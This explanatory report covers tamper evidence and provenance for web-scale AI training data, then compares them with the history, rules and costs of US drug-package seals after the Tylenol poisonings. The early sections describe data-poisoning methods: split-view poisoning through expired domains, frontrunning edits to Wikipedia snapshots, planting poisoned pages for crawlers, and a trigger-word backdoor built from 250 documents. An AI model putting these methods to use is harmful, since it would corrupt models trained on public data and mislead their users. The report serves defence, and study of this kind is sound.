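# Tamper evidence and provenance for AI training data: detecting deliberate poisoning of public corpora

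## What are tamper evidence and provenance for training data?

An AI model learns from a corpus, a large collection of text or images, and the largest corpora come from the open web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can plant material meant to corrupt models trained on it. Tamper evidence and provenance are two protections against this. A corpus is tamper-evident if anyone who inspects it can tell whether it has been altered. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and what people have done to it since. How much either can achieve depends on how a web page reaches a model and when in that process someone first makes a trustworthy record.

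### From web page to training set

The route begins with a publisher, meaning whoever runs a website, who can rewrite or delete a page at any time. Publishers also lease their domain names. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that when a lease lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve whatever they like from the old addresses.

Next, a program called a crawler visits web addresses and downloads what it finds. Some AI developers run their own, but the best-known public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit with about 18 staff that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a publisher states what crawlers may fetch, and prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links. Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly every month, and by its count the one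 for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Such a copy is called a snapshot, but its pages can be downloaded almost two weeks apart. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and took in 40.2 million hosts.

Common Crawl stores each server's full response in an archive file that it describes as immutable once written, and it supplies extracted text and metadata in separate files. According to Skeptric's *Common Crawl Index Athena*, the index lists each page's retrieval time, its exact position in the archive, and a digest (a short fingerprint of the content). This is a modest provenance record because it records what an address served at a given time, but not who wrote it.

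Maintainers, the people or bodies that compile and distribute corpora, discard nearly all of a raw crawl because most of it is useless for training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this process in unusual detail. The team began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then used a classifier to score the remaining documents for quality and sampled from them by topic and score, repeating some of the best. Web pages make up about three quarters of the resulting mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and academic papers and computer code make up most of the rest.

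The team took these steps to improve quality and efficiency, but the steps also affect how vulnerable the data is to tampering. The team kept the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near copies, so a page that somebody had subtly altered could replace its earlier, clean version. A planted page that the classifier rated highly could also enter the training mix more than once.

Many pages are handled by more groups than this. *Olmo 3* took some of its text, already extracted, from another group's pool. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish corpus built from FineWeb2, which is itself a filtered version of Common Crawl. The developers applied their own filter to FineWeb2's Turkish pages, then added pages directly from newer monthly crawls. Common Crawl is not the only starting point. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) draws on Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, where text extraction,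 quality filters and deduplication reduced 3.44 billion entries to 148 million.

Maintainers distribute the finished corpus either as a copy of the data or as a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, from which developers download the contents themselves. LAION-5B is a list of some five billion image addresses with captions; the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons for distributing lists. The choice matters a great deal for security because everyone who downloads a copied corpus should receive the same bytes, while two developers who work through the same list a year apart may receive quite different images, and both sets may differ from what the maintainer saw.

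The developer, the company or group that trains the model, handles the page last and seldom discloses enough for an outsider to retrace the page's route. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 language model releases, all with at least public weights, against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. No release met all 24, and the mean was 8.9. Of the 27 releases that offered weights but little of the training data or code, five adequately explained how the developer acquired its data. Naming Common Crawl as a source is not enough, because it doesn't show which pages the developer selected or how it transformed them.

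### Poisoning, error and spam

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Anthropic, an AI developer, ran an experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The models produced gibberish after a prompt containing the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. It took 250 planted documents to do this in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to type it.

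The web is also full of false, garbled and worthless text that nobody wrote to attack a model. Large models cope with this surprisingly well. Carlini and colleagues contrast their resilience to random noise with their weakness against adversarial noise, where a tiny amount can cause a targeted mistake. A plausible explanation is that random errors push a model in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas a poisoner's examples all push it in the same direction.

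Spam is harder to separate from poisoning, since spammers also act on purpose. But spammers usually target human readers and search engines, using tricks that leave recognisable marks. *Olmo 3* reports removing web documents with common spam phrases, and academic PDFs in which spam or search-optimisation keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words. Poisoned documents do not have to contain such phrases or keywords, so these filters can miss them.

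Poisoning therefore differs from error in intent, which cannot be determined from the data alone. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and five other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, treats the two together for this or a similar reason. It advises buyers to verify third-party data before use because it may be inaccurate, whether by accident or through malice. A technical check can establish that a page changed, but establishing why requires other evidence.

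### What a seal on a pill bottle shows

A sealed bottle of pills is tamper-resistant if it is hard to open and refill without leaving a trace. It is tamper-evident if the trace is apparent to whoever inspects the bottle. A tamper-resistant bottle may not be tamper-evident, because the trace could be a few torn fibres under a carefully reglued seal, which a shopper would never notice.

US drug regulators took up package tampering after a poisoner killed people with Tylenol capsules in 1982. The current eCFR rule, *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products*, requires a package to have at least one indicator or barrier whose breach or absence should give consumers visible evidence of tampering. Its opening paragraph still uses the older word "tamper-resistant", so the rule does not fully separate the two terms.

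The rule also addresses two ways to defeat a seal. An attacker might replace a broken band with a new one, so the packaging must be distinctive, either through a design that common materials and processes cannot reproduce or through an identifying mark such as a logo. An attacker might also remove the band, and without a label, the bottle would then look like one that never had a band. So a label must name the seal, and the manufacturer must place the label where it will survive the seal's removal.

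Integrity means that data is the same now as when somebody recorded it. In this example, it means that the pills in the bottle are the ones that went in at the factory. Provenance is the record of which factory made the batch, who packed it and who has had it since. A bottle can have either without the other. An intact seal on a bottle of unknown origin guarantees only that the pills haven't changed since the bottle was sealed, and if the band is torn, even a perfect record of the bottle's history can't show that the pills are unchanged. Neither integrity nor provenance shows that the pills were any good when the factory sealed them.

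Official usage sometimes mixes integrity with provenance. The US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which the NSA guidance adopts, covers how much data deserves trust because of its provenance and lineage. It applies the narrower sense, "not changed unexpectedly", only to data in movement. The narrower sense is more useful for judging what a seal can do.

### Hashes and signatures

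A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, is the nearest thing to a seal for digital data. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues suggest, turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same fingerprint, but changing a single bit yields a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

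When a maintainer first collects an item *x*, they compute its hash, *h* = *H*(*x*), and publish *h* with the corpus. A developer who later downloads an item *x′* from the same address computes *H*(*x′*) and discards *x′* if the result differs from *h*.

A match proves, for all practical purposes, that *x′* is identical to *x*. It does not prove who computed the hash or when, or whether *x* is true or safe. If the maintainer keeps the hashes where an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash, the developer will not be able to detect the change by comparing them.

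A hash mismatch proves only that something changed. Carlini and colleagues compared 3.3 million captioned images that researchers had downloaded in 2018 with what the same web addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode images, so a developer who rejected every mismatch would have discarded 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless.

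With text, the maintainers' own processing makes verification difficult, because every step creates a new file. Once someone strips the menus and advertisements from a page, the result no longer matches the digest in the crawler's index. To keep later versions verifiable, each maintainer has to hash the output of each step and record what the step did. The NSA guidance recommends something similar, an append-only log that records each lasting change as a new entry without overwriting the old one. A pipeline that computes hashes does not necessarily track changes this way. The *Olmo 3* team used hashes to find and delete duplicate documents.

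A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with the data (in practice, with its hash) to produce a code, and anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the data. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed this data and that the data has not changed since. It does not show whether the signer was honest or careful, or whether they had stolen the key. Certificate authorities confirm that a key belongs to a particular newspaper or university, because the key itself does not identify its owner.

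A signature does not guarantee that content is true, since a poisoner can sign data too. The NSA guidance quotes a warning that content credentials, which are signed metadata that can record a media file's origin and edits, do not on their own let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

### Before, after and from the start

Hashes and signatures take effect at the moment of recording, when somebody first copies a page or computes its fingerprint. Poisoning attacks on public corpora can be classified by whether the attacker acted before or after that moment.

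An attacker can change data after a maintainer has recorded it. If the corpus is a list of web addresses, the attacker can do this without breaking into any system, by buying an expired domain and serving new images from the listed addresses. Developers who download the corpus later then get different images from the ones the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. An attacker could also alter a stored copy of a corpus, or a file on its way to a developer. A hash exposes all of these changes if the maintainer computed it before the change and the developer checks it. A maintainer who hashes only the finished corpus cannot detect a change made during filtering.

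The same check cannot detect changes made just before the data is recorded. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, and its volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article shortly before it is copied into the snapshot, where the edit can remain after volunteers have corrected the live page. The snapshot's hash will still be valid, because the maintainer computed it after the edit was included. The evidence of the attack is in the article's edit history, which records both the bad edit and its reversal. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back for a time and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the interval.

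If the data was harmful when first published, there may be no alteration to detect. An attacker can put a poisoned page on an ordinary website and wait for a crawler to collect it. The hash will match, any signature will be genuine, and the provenance record will correctly name a site that the attacker runs. A seal applied when the page is recorded doesn't help, because the page is already poisoned. Carlini and colleagues point out that collections such as Common Crawl have no trusted "golden" snapshot to compare against and no curator to spot malicious edits. Honest publishers can also change their pages by any amount, so even a drastic change between versions is little evidence of poisoning. Provenance may help later, since an investigator who has found one bad page can look for others from the same source, but somebody has to find the first one by other means.

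## How did sealed medicine packages become law?

Before 1982, US law required seals on only a few kinds of product, and ordinary painkillers were not among them. Eye preparations and milk needed seals to protect their sterility or quality. Liquor needed them for tax reasons, and none of these rules dealt with malicious contamination, as Sneden (1983) explains in *Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*. Tamper-resistant packaging dates from the early 1900s, and manufacturers used it mainly against shoppers who stole or sampled the goods, or who switched caps to pay a lower price, according to Hamm (1983) in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*.

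### The Tylenol poisonings

On 29 September 1982, Adam Janus, a 27-year-old man in a Chicago suburb, bought a bottle of Extra-Strength Tylenol at a supermarket, took two capsules at home and died within hours. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* recounts how his brother and sister-in-law, who had come to the house to mourn, took Tylenol for their headaches and died too. Mary Kellerman, a 12-year-old girl, had died six miles away that morning. After emergency workers connected the deaths, investigators found cyanide in the Tylenol from both homes. Three more women in the area died, one of whom had bought her bottle on the night of the 29th.

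The capsules were hollow, hard gelatin shells made of two halves that a person could pull apart, refill and push back together. They came in a snap-top plastic bottle with cotton wadding in the neck, inside a cardboard carton. Neither the bottle nor the carton had a seal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, acknowledged that the packaging met all its requirements.

Investigators cleared the factories and concluded that someone had added the cyanide after the bottles reached the shops. According to Hamm, the poisoner probably placed a few contaminated capsules in each of eight bottles and returned the bottles to the front of the displays, where they sold quickly. A seal applied at the factory can expose tampering that happens later.

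### The recall and the demand for one rule

McNeil Consumer Products, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Tylenol, first recalled two production lots, about 93,000 bottles by Sneden's account. As investigators linked other lots to the deaths, the total rose to about 171,000. On 5 October, California authorities found strychnine in three more bottles. McNeil recalled all Tylenol capsules nationwide except those in blister packs, which enclose each dose separately. The recall now covered some 31 million bottles. Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024) puts their retail value at over $100 million.

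The company recalled far more bottles than the eight in which investigators had found cyanide and the three in which they had found strychnine. An opened bottle looked much like an untouched one, so the company had no quick way to tell which bottles someone had opened. Tylenol had earned 17 percent of Johnson & Johnson's net income the year before, and the brand later recovered. No court has convicted anyone of the Chicago murders.

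Other people soon imitated the crime. According to Time, authorities counted 270 product-tampering incidents over the following month, including pins in Halloween candy and a mercury compound in Excedrin, another painkiller. Sneden reports injuries but no deaths from the copycat cases of those two months.

Local governments acted first. In early October Cook County, which includes Chicago, approved an ordinance requiring sealed containers for every drug sold there without a prescription, and the city of Chicago proposed a similar one. For companies that sold the same bottle across the country, a single federal rule was better than many different local ones. The manufacturers' trade body, the Proprietary Association, agreed that regulation was necessary, asked the FDA to write it, and set up two committees to recommend specific measures. Congress also pressed the FDA, which was criticised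 at a House hearing two weeks after the first deaths for never having considered the danger. The health secretary, Richard Schweiker, directed the FDA to draft a national regulation, which Hamm notes would override state and local packaging requirements.

### The rule of 5 November 1982

The FDA published its rule five weeks after the first deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) reported that the drug industry backed the rule, which was meant to reassure alarmed customers. The FDA issued the rule as final and took comments only afterwards. It published its replies in April 1983 in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (1983), and they explain the agency's reasoning better than the text of the rule does.

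The definition, nearly the same as today's, required a broken or missing barrier to give consumers visible evidence of tampering, so a trace that only a laboratory could find did not qualify. It did not require the package to be hard to open. When health and consumer groups worried that elderly people would struggle with the new packages, the FDA replied that a fragile paper seal over the mouth of a bottle could comply, since anyone could see if it was torn. Hamm points out that the rule contained no test of effectiveness, unlike the earlier rule on child-resistant closures. Whether a package gave "visible evidence" was therefore a matter of judgement.

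The rule also required the barrier to be distinctive, as it still does, and manufacturers complained that they didn't know what this meant. The FDA based its answer on what the public could easily buy. Foil pouches and bubble packs qualified by themselves because suppliers sold the materials mostly in bulk to manufacturers. Seals made of plain tape, clear plastic or paper had to carry an identifying mark. The mark didn't have to be unique to one company, because the FDA expected manufacturers to keep close control of their printed supplies. When one commenter objected to the claim that distinctive packaging would "prevent" the substitution of a seal, the FDA agreed and changed the wording to "reduce the likelihood".

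The label had to describe the seal and, after the 1983 clarification, mention any mark on it. The FDA gave this example: "For your protection, this bottle has an imprinted seal around the neck." The agency strongly urged manufacturers to warn against buying a package with a broken or missing seal, but did not require the warning.

The seal also didn't have to be visible before purchase. One commenter argued that people would have to open packages in the shop to check a seal under a cap. The FDA replied that requiring visible evidence at the point of sale would rule out many designs, raise costs and delay the change, and that a customer who found a broken seal at home could return the product. That is a reasonable answer if customers check the seal before taking the pills, and the whole arrangement depended on them doing so.

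Manufacturers were free to choose the technology. The FDA listed 11 kinds of packaging as examples, but using one did not guarantee compliance because some versions worked better than others. The agency rejected the cellulose band, which goes on wet and shrinks as it dries, because even people outside the industry knew how to remove it and put it back. It accepted the heat-shrink band because the method of removing one was not well known to the public. The standard therefore protected against amateurs, and that protection could weaken as knowledge of how to remove the seals spread.

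The requirements took effect in stages. From 7 February 1983, manufacturers had to use tamper-resistant packages for the products that the FDA thought most vulnerable, including hard capsules, liquid medicines and preparations for the eyes, ears and nose. Tablets, suppositories and one-piece soft capsules followed on 5 May 1983, which was also the deadline for labels and distinctive seals on all covered products. By 6 February 1984, all stock in shops had to comply, no matter when it was packed. According to Hamm, a single early deadline would have made companies compete for scarce materials and machinery, which would have raised prices and forced companies that couldn't get supplies to stop selling their products.

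Two commenters thought 1984 was far too late. The FDA replied that an earlier date might cause shortages and much higher prices, and it relied on consumer demand to prompt manufacturers and shops to replace old stock as new packages became available. Two other commenters argued that the FDA had no power to set a date for goods already on the shelf, because this would retroactively punish companies for packages that were lawful when made. The FDA answered that the constitutional ban on retroactive laws applies to criminal penalties, not civil regulation.

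### What the rule left out

The rule covered drugs that a stranger could handle before the sale. It did not cover prescription drugs, because a pharmacist keeps them until they are sold. The FDA also excluded over-the-counter drugs that manufacturers sold directly to hospitals or doctors, or that people bought by mail, from vending machines or at the door, because strangers could not handle those before the sale either. The same drug needed a seal if a shop put it on an open shelf.

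Some products were exempt even when sold on an open shelf. The FDA exempted toothpaste because it thought tampering was less likely and less dangerous than with products people swallow, and it later exempted skin products for much the same reason. Insulin was exempt because it usually sat in a refrigerator behind the counter, in a vial that was already tamper-resistant. In 1983 the agency also exempted lozenges, which look distinctive and would show physical damage.

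Aerosol cans are hard to tamper with, but tampering might leave no visible sign. The FDA exempted them from the labelling requirement because no label could tell buyers what to look for. In 1983 it also rejected requests from several commenters to replace the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", because aerosol cans were always tamper-resistant but not always tamper-evident.

Many consumers asked the FDA for a wider rule, pointing out that people had already tampered with food. The FDA declined to extend the rule, but it covered a few related products, such as mouthwash and contact lens solution, under companion rules.

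### Tampering becomes a federal crime

The packaging rule placed duties on manufacturers but did not punish poisoners. Two consumers urged the FDA to make drug tampering a capital crime, which it had no authority to do. The FBI had worked on the Chicago case, but Reagan (1983) explained in *Statement on Signing the Federal Anti-Tampering Act* that the Justice Department had found federal jurisdiction doubtful and that the only penalties were for minor offences. Congress passed a remedy in its 1981–82 session, but attached it to a bill that Reagan vetoed in January 1983 because of unrelated provisions.

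The Federal Anti-Tampering Act became law that October. It made tampering with food, drugs, cosmetics and other consumer products a federal crime, and allowed a sentence of up to life in prison and a fine of $100,000 if someone died. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products* notes that the Act also covers related conduct, including threats to tamper and false reports of tampering. Congress has since replaced several of the fixed fines and, according to the U.S. Code, amended the law again through the Product Packaging Protection Act of 2002.

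The Act covered more than the one class of goods in the packaging rule, and it could apply to tampering with a food that had no seal. But a threat of prison deters only people who expect to be caught, and the Chicago poisoner was never caught.

### Revision after failure

The first test of the new system came in 1986, when poisoned capsules killed three people. One was Diane Elsroth, who took Tylenol in Westchester County, New York. Her death led to a lawsuit over the packaging. Johnson & Johnson had already adopted a carton with glued flaps, a plastic seal over the cap and neck, and a foil seal under the cap. The company then replaced Tylenol capsules with the caplet, a solid pill it had introduced in 1984.

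The other two victims, Bruce Nickell and Sue Snow, took Excedrin capsules that Nickell's wife, Stella, had filled with cyanide. She wanted her husband's death to look like random tampering because that would increase the insurance payment. Snow was a stranger who bought another of the poisoned bottles. Stella Nickell was the first person convicted under the Anti-Tampering Act, and in 1988 a court sentenced her to two 90-year terms.

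All the known deaths from contaminated over-the-counter drugs, in 1982 and 1986, involved two-piece hard capsules. According to an FDA notice reported in Citeline's *Acceptable Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, many manufacturers switched to other forms or sealed their capsules without waiting for a new rule. In February 1989 the FDA amended its rule to require two tamper-resistant packaging features for hard capsules from February 1990, or one if the manufacturer also sealed the capsules themselves. The agency reasoned that a second feature would give consumers another chance to notice something wrong.

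A year after that requirement took effect, two people in Washington State died from cyanide in counterfeit Sudafed capsules and a third became gravely ill, even though the packaging had worked as the rule intended. The FDA's proposal for a new rule, *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994), acknowledges that the package had met the standard and that the signs of tampering were obvious.

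In response, the FDA withdrew its approval from some of the seals manufacturers were using. The FDA's *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992), a guide to how the agency would apply the rule, ruled out ordinary tape seals and some foam seals because a person could remove and reattach them without a trace. Glued carton flaps no longer counted either. Tinted wrappers no longer qualified as distinctive, because the public might be able to get the same or similar material. The guide also stopped manufacturers from printing the warning about the seal only on the bottle cap, because an attacker could substitute an unmarked cap.

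These changes show an advantage of the 1982 definition, which described what a seal had to achieve and did not name approved products. When people learned to defeat a seal, the FDA could reject it without rewriting the rule. But someone had to keep checking the seals, because one that complied in 1983 might be useless ten years later.

### Why the FDA did not ban capsules

The obvious alternative was to stop selling two-piece capsules over the counter, since they were the form of medicine that poisoners kept using. An FDA task force considered such a ban after the 1991 deaths, as well as moving capsules behind the pharmacy counter. The manufacturers' association opposed a ban. So did Washington State's health secretary, Kristine Gebbie, who testified that "you cannot regulate against someone who is devious and determined," according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

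The FDA settled the matter in its final rule, and *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) sets out the reasons. Many people find capsules easier to swallow than tablets. Some drugs become unstable when pressed into tablets, and capsules suit medicines that release their contents slowly. Capsules also survive shipping better than uncoated tablets and generally need fewer of the inactive ingredients that can cause allergic reactions. Their colours and printing help doctors identify a drug after an overdose. The agency took this case largely from the manufacturers' association, which had an interest in the outcome, but that interest doesn't disprove the advantages. Moving capsules behind the counter would have preserved most of them, but the FDA objected that shoppers could no longer compare products easily and that pharmacies, short of space,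 would stock fewer.

The FDA also argued that a ban would give people a false sense of security, so that they would stop checking tablets and liquids for tampering. This argument is less convincing, because when four commenters made the same objection to sealed capsules, the FDA replied that the added security "may have some basis in fact". The same could be said of a ban, since every known death had involved this kind of capsule. The case for keeping capsules rests mainly on their usefulness and on whether sealing them could remove enough of the danger.

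### Why a few unsealed capsules mattered

The 1998 rule required manufacturers to seal every two-piece hard capsule sold as an over-the-counter drug, and to put the capsules in a package with at least one tamper-evident feature. They could seal a capsule with a band around the join, or fuse the halves with sound waves, solvents or gentle heat. The FDA thought it virtually impossible to open such a capsule and put it back together without leaving obvious signs. It also thought damage to the capsule might be easier to notice than damage to the package. An attacker can remove a film wrapper or a neck band, and a buyer who doesn't know the product normally has one sees nothing wrong.

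Two commenters considered the new requirement almost pointless, because most manufacturers already sealed their capsules. The FDA accepted an estimate that only 22 products were still unsealed. But those products could make the seals on other capsules less effective. A poisoner could attack a sealed brand without defeating its seal, by buying similar-looking unsealed capsules, filling them with poison and putting them in the sealed brand's package. As long as buyers were used to unsealed capsules, a missing seal was weak evidence of tampering. Universal sealing would make such substitutes harder to get and easier to recognise.

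The same reasoning applies to digital signatures. If developers accept unsigned files alongside signed ones in a corpus, an attacker doesn't need to forge a signature. For medicines, the FDA only partly closed this gap. Its rule did not apply to vitamins and other dietary supplements, so manufacturers could still sell those in unsealed capsules, and a poisoner could presumably still buy them to tamper with.

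Manufacturers had a year to comply with the sealing requirement. The FDA had also proposed a date after which shops could no longer sell old stock, as in 1984, but it dropped the idea. According to the trade magazine Packaging World, the manufacturers' association had warned that shops might send back all their capsules if they couldn't tell which were unsealed. The FDA expected very few unsealed capsules to remain on sale after two years anyway. The eCFR text of August 2026 still contains the sealing requirement and the exemptions for insulin, toothpaste, lozenges and skin products.

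### From "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident"

The FDA now also adopted the term "tamper-evident", which it had rejected in 1983. It had come to think that "tamper-resistant" drew attention to the strength of the package and could suggest that a seal was hard to break. Seals are often easy to break but hard to break without leaving a mark. Manufacturers could no longer label a product tamper-resistant or tamper-proof, though they did not have to use the new term. The label had to list every tamper-evident feature they relied on to comply, including seals inside the package and on the capsules, because some companies had been describing only the outer ones. Manufacturers had until November 2000 to replace the old term, which gave most of them time to make the change in a routine reprint.

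Most commenters supported the new term, although 14 of them said it would work only alongside a campaign to teach people what to check. One critic thought the rule moved the burden of preventing tampering from the industry to "unsuspecting sick and poor consumers". The FDA disagreed, noting that manufacturers had to pay for the extra seals, but it conceded that since nobody can make a tamper-proof package, consumers "must take some responsibility for protecting themselves".

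## What did the seals cost, and who paid?

In the early 1980s, a seal on a bottle of painkillers cost a few cents. Estimates of what the 1982 rule cost the drug industry range from $20 million a year to billions of dollars in lost share value. They differ partly because they counted different things, but some of the gap remains hard to explain. A court later had to decide who should bear the loss when the seals failed and a customer died.

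### The forecasts

The FDA published a cost forecast with its rule, and Hamm quotes the forecast at length. The agency expected the rule to affect about 2 billion retail packages a year. Its expert committee estimated that a seal would cost from a fraction of a cent, for some shrink seals, to several cents, for bubble packs and seals applied by hand. Assuming an average of 1 to 2 cents, the FDA estimated that the industry would spend $20 million to $40 million a year, plus a one-time $5 million to $10 million for new labels. Packaging machines cost from under $100 to over $100,000 each, but the agency thought they would add little to the cost of a package.

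The FDA multiplied its average cost of 1 to 2 cents per package by all 2 billion packages, although it believed that 10 to 30% of them already had a suitable seal. It also thought that many manufacturers would have added seals without a rule. For both reasons, the forecast overstated what the rule itself would cost, if the average was right.

The Proprietary Association expected the new packages to cost consumers 2 to 10 cents each, which could include a profit margin as well as the cost of the seal. A securities analyst predicted that prices would rise by 1 or 2%.

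Two packaging manufacturers objected that the FDA had named the cheapest and most expensive systems. The agency replied in the Federal Register that nobody would choose a seal from the FDA's cost figures alone, because companies also had to consider their products, their existing machines and what suppliers could deliver. Hamm's survey mostly supported this, as companies gave more weight to effectiveness and fit with their existing packages than to cost itself.

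### What manufacturers reported

In May 1983, while the rule was still taking effect in stages, Hamm, a master's student at Michigan State University's packaging school, surveyed the companies that had to follow it. She sent questionnaires to 56 of the roughly 82 US companies that made drugs covered by the rule and received 20 replies, 14 of them usable. The sample was not random, because she took the names from lists of people who had dealt with the school. She reported that no small manufacturer took part and warned that small firms' costs might differ.

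On average, the firms paid 1.4 cents a package for sealing materials, 1.85 cents for machinery and 0.39 cents for labour. New label artwork added almost nothing, so the total was about 3.7 cents. For a company that packed 19 million units a year, the survey average, this came to about $704,000 in the first year. Hamm concluded that manufacturers were paying almost double what the FDA had predicted.

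Half of that total is machinery, a figure based on answers from only four firms. One put its band-applying machines at 6 to 7 cents a package in the first year, while the other answers were half a cent or less. Machines last for years, and if that firm had spread the expense over seven, as another respondent did, the average for machinery would have been about half a cent and the total a little over 2 cents, close to the top of the FDA's range. But Hamm's figure for materials may be too low, because she gave every material equal weight and the most widely used ones were also the most expensive.

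Labour costs per package depended heavily on scale. One firm spent an extra $60,000 on labour for 30 million packages, or 0.2 cents each. Another spent $16,000 for 250,000 packages, or more than 6 cents each. The average of 0.39 cents mostly reflects the firms with long production runs, so it is a poor guide to what a small manufacturer would have paid.

Sealing also slowed some production lines. Six of the 13 firms reported reductions in speed of between 5 and 50%, and Hamm's average reduction of 19% covers only those six. Six others reported no change and one reported a 10% increase, so the average reduction across all 13 was about 8%. Some slowdowns were temporary, because firms used manual labour during the changeover. Hamm could not put a price on the lost speed and left it out of the total.

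The companies that sold seals and sealing machines did well. Of the 40 that gave Hamm usable answers, 25 expected higher sales. The dozen that gave figures expected an average increase of nearly $2.2 million a year. Hamm subtracted what suppliers spent on equipment, labour and advertising and described the remaining $1.4 million as a gain. But she didn't subtract the cost of making the extra goods, so their profit must have been smaller.

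The industry later gave much higher figures. In November 1986, NZPA-Reuter's *Safe packaging will cost millions* reported the Proprietary Association's estimate that the industry had spent between half a billion and a billion dollars on tamper-resistant packaging. Spread over 2 billion packages a year for four years, that is roughly 6 to 12 cents each. The money went to new equipment, changes to production, printed material and, in some cases, new factories, and some of it probably paid for more than seals. In the same report, package designer Howard Alport put the cost of tamper-evident packaging at 2 to 5 cents a unit, much closer to Hamm's result.

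According to Citeline, the association surveyed 25 member companies in August 1986 and estimated that adding a second seal to capsule packages would cost a large company $568,000 in capital and first-year running costs, and a company with sales below $20 million $93,000. The FDA applied the lower figure to as many as 100 small manufacturers outside the association and estimated a cost of about $36 million for the whole industry.

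### What shoppers paid

Half the manufacturers told Hamm that they would not pass the cost on to customers. Those that planned to pass it on expected to raise prices by an average of 7.5 cents a package, and by as much as 15 cents. The average expected increase was about twice the average cost in her survey.

Hamm then checked prices around Lansing, Michigan. Wholesalers had raised the prices of all 12 products she asked about, by 13 to 57 cents, or 7 to 36%. She also bought aspirin, acetaminophen (the drug in Tylenol) and cold capsules from a supermarket and a drugstore at intervals between December 1982 and July 1983. The average rise over the six comparisons was 16.7 cents. The largest rise, from $1.39 to $1.79, was for a pack of 24 acetaminophen tablets. Hamm inferred that the price rises would cost consumers much more than the rule had cost the industry.

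Hamm may have been right, but her prices can't establish it because she had no comparison group of similar goods that the rule did not affect. The closest she had were the aspirin, already sold in a sealed carton, and the cold capsules, already sold in a blister pack. Neither needed a new seal, yet at the drugstore the aspirin went up by 10 cents and the cold capsules by 30. Something else was raising prices, and she mentions inflation as one possibility. The acetaminophen rose by more, but it is a single drug, and the Tylenol recall had just disrupted its market.

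### The fall in drug company shares

A new rule can also cost a company's owners money before the company buys any seals. Investors value a share by the profits they expect from it, so the price should fall as soon as they learn of an expense the company cannot pass on. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, used share prices to estimate the packaging rule's effect.

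Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Another 28 pharmaceutical companies lost an average of $310 million each, about $8.68 billion in all. Their shares fell around the proceedings that led to the packaging rule, not around the time of the murders, and Dowdell and colleagues took this as evidence that regulation had caused the losses.

The FDA's forecast provides a check on this. An expense of *C* dollars a year for ever has a present value of *C*/*r*, where *r* is the yearly rate at which investors discount future money. Take the top of the FDA's range, $40 million a year, and a discount rate of 10%:

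$40 million ÷ 0.10 = $400 million

That is less than a twentieth of $8.68 billion, even if manufacturers absorbed the whole expense. Hamm's 3.7 cents a package would give $740 million, and ten cents, the top of the trade association's forecast, would give $2 billion. To account for the whole fall, the seals would have had to cost $868 million a year, or 43 cents a package, when a small pack of acetaminophen sold for $1.39. Packaging costs alone therefore cannot explain the fall.

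Investors may have been worried about lawsuits or further rules, such as a ban on capsules. Hamm noted in 1983 that a company could comply with the rule and still lose a case over tampering, since juries would decide liability, and that insurance against such cases would raise the price of medicines. This explanation fits the timing fairly well, because the rule-making treated tampering as a problem for every manufacturer, not just for the makers of Tylenol.

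Another possibility is that investors expected shoppers to turn against capsules of every brand. After the second Tylenol poisoning, in 1986, one wholesaler anticipated a "spillover of fear" and did not plan to order extra stocks of rival capsules, according to Citeline's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time*. But if investors had feared this in 1982, the rivals' shares should have fallen when news of the murders broke. The rivals redoubled their advertising in the hope of overtaking Tylenol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*.

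The estimate may also be too high. The rule-making took weeks, and shares in drug companies tend to move together, so any other bad news for the industry then could have lowered all 28 share prices and looked like an effect of the rule. Many drug companies also earned much of their money from prescription medicines, which the rule did not cover, so an average loss of $310 million is harder to attribute to seals. The $8.68 billion is better evidence of investors' pessimism about drug companies during the rule-making than of the rule's cost.

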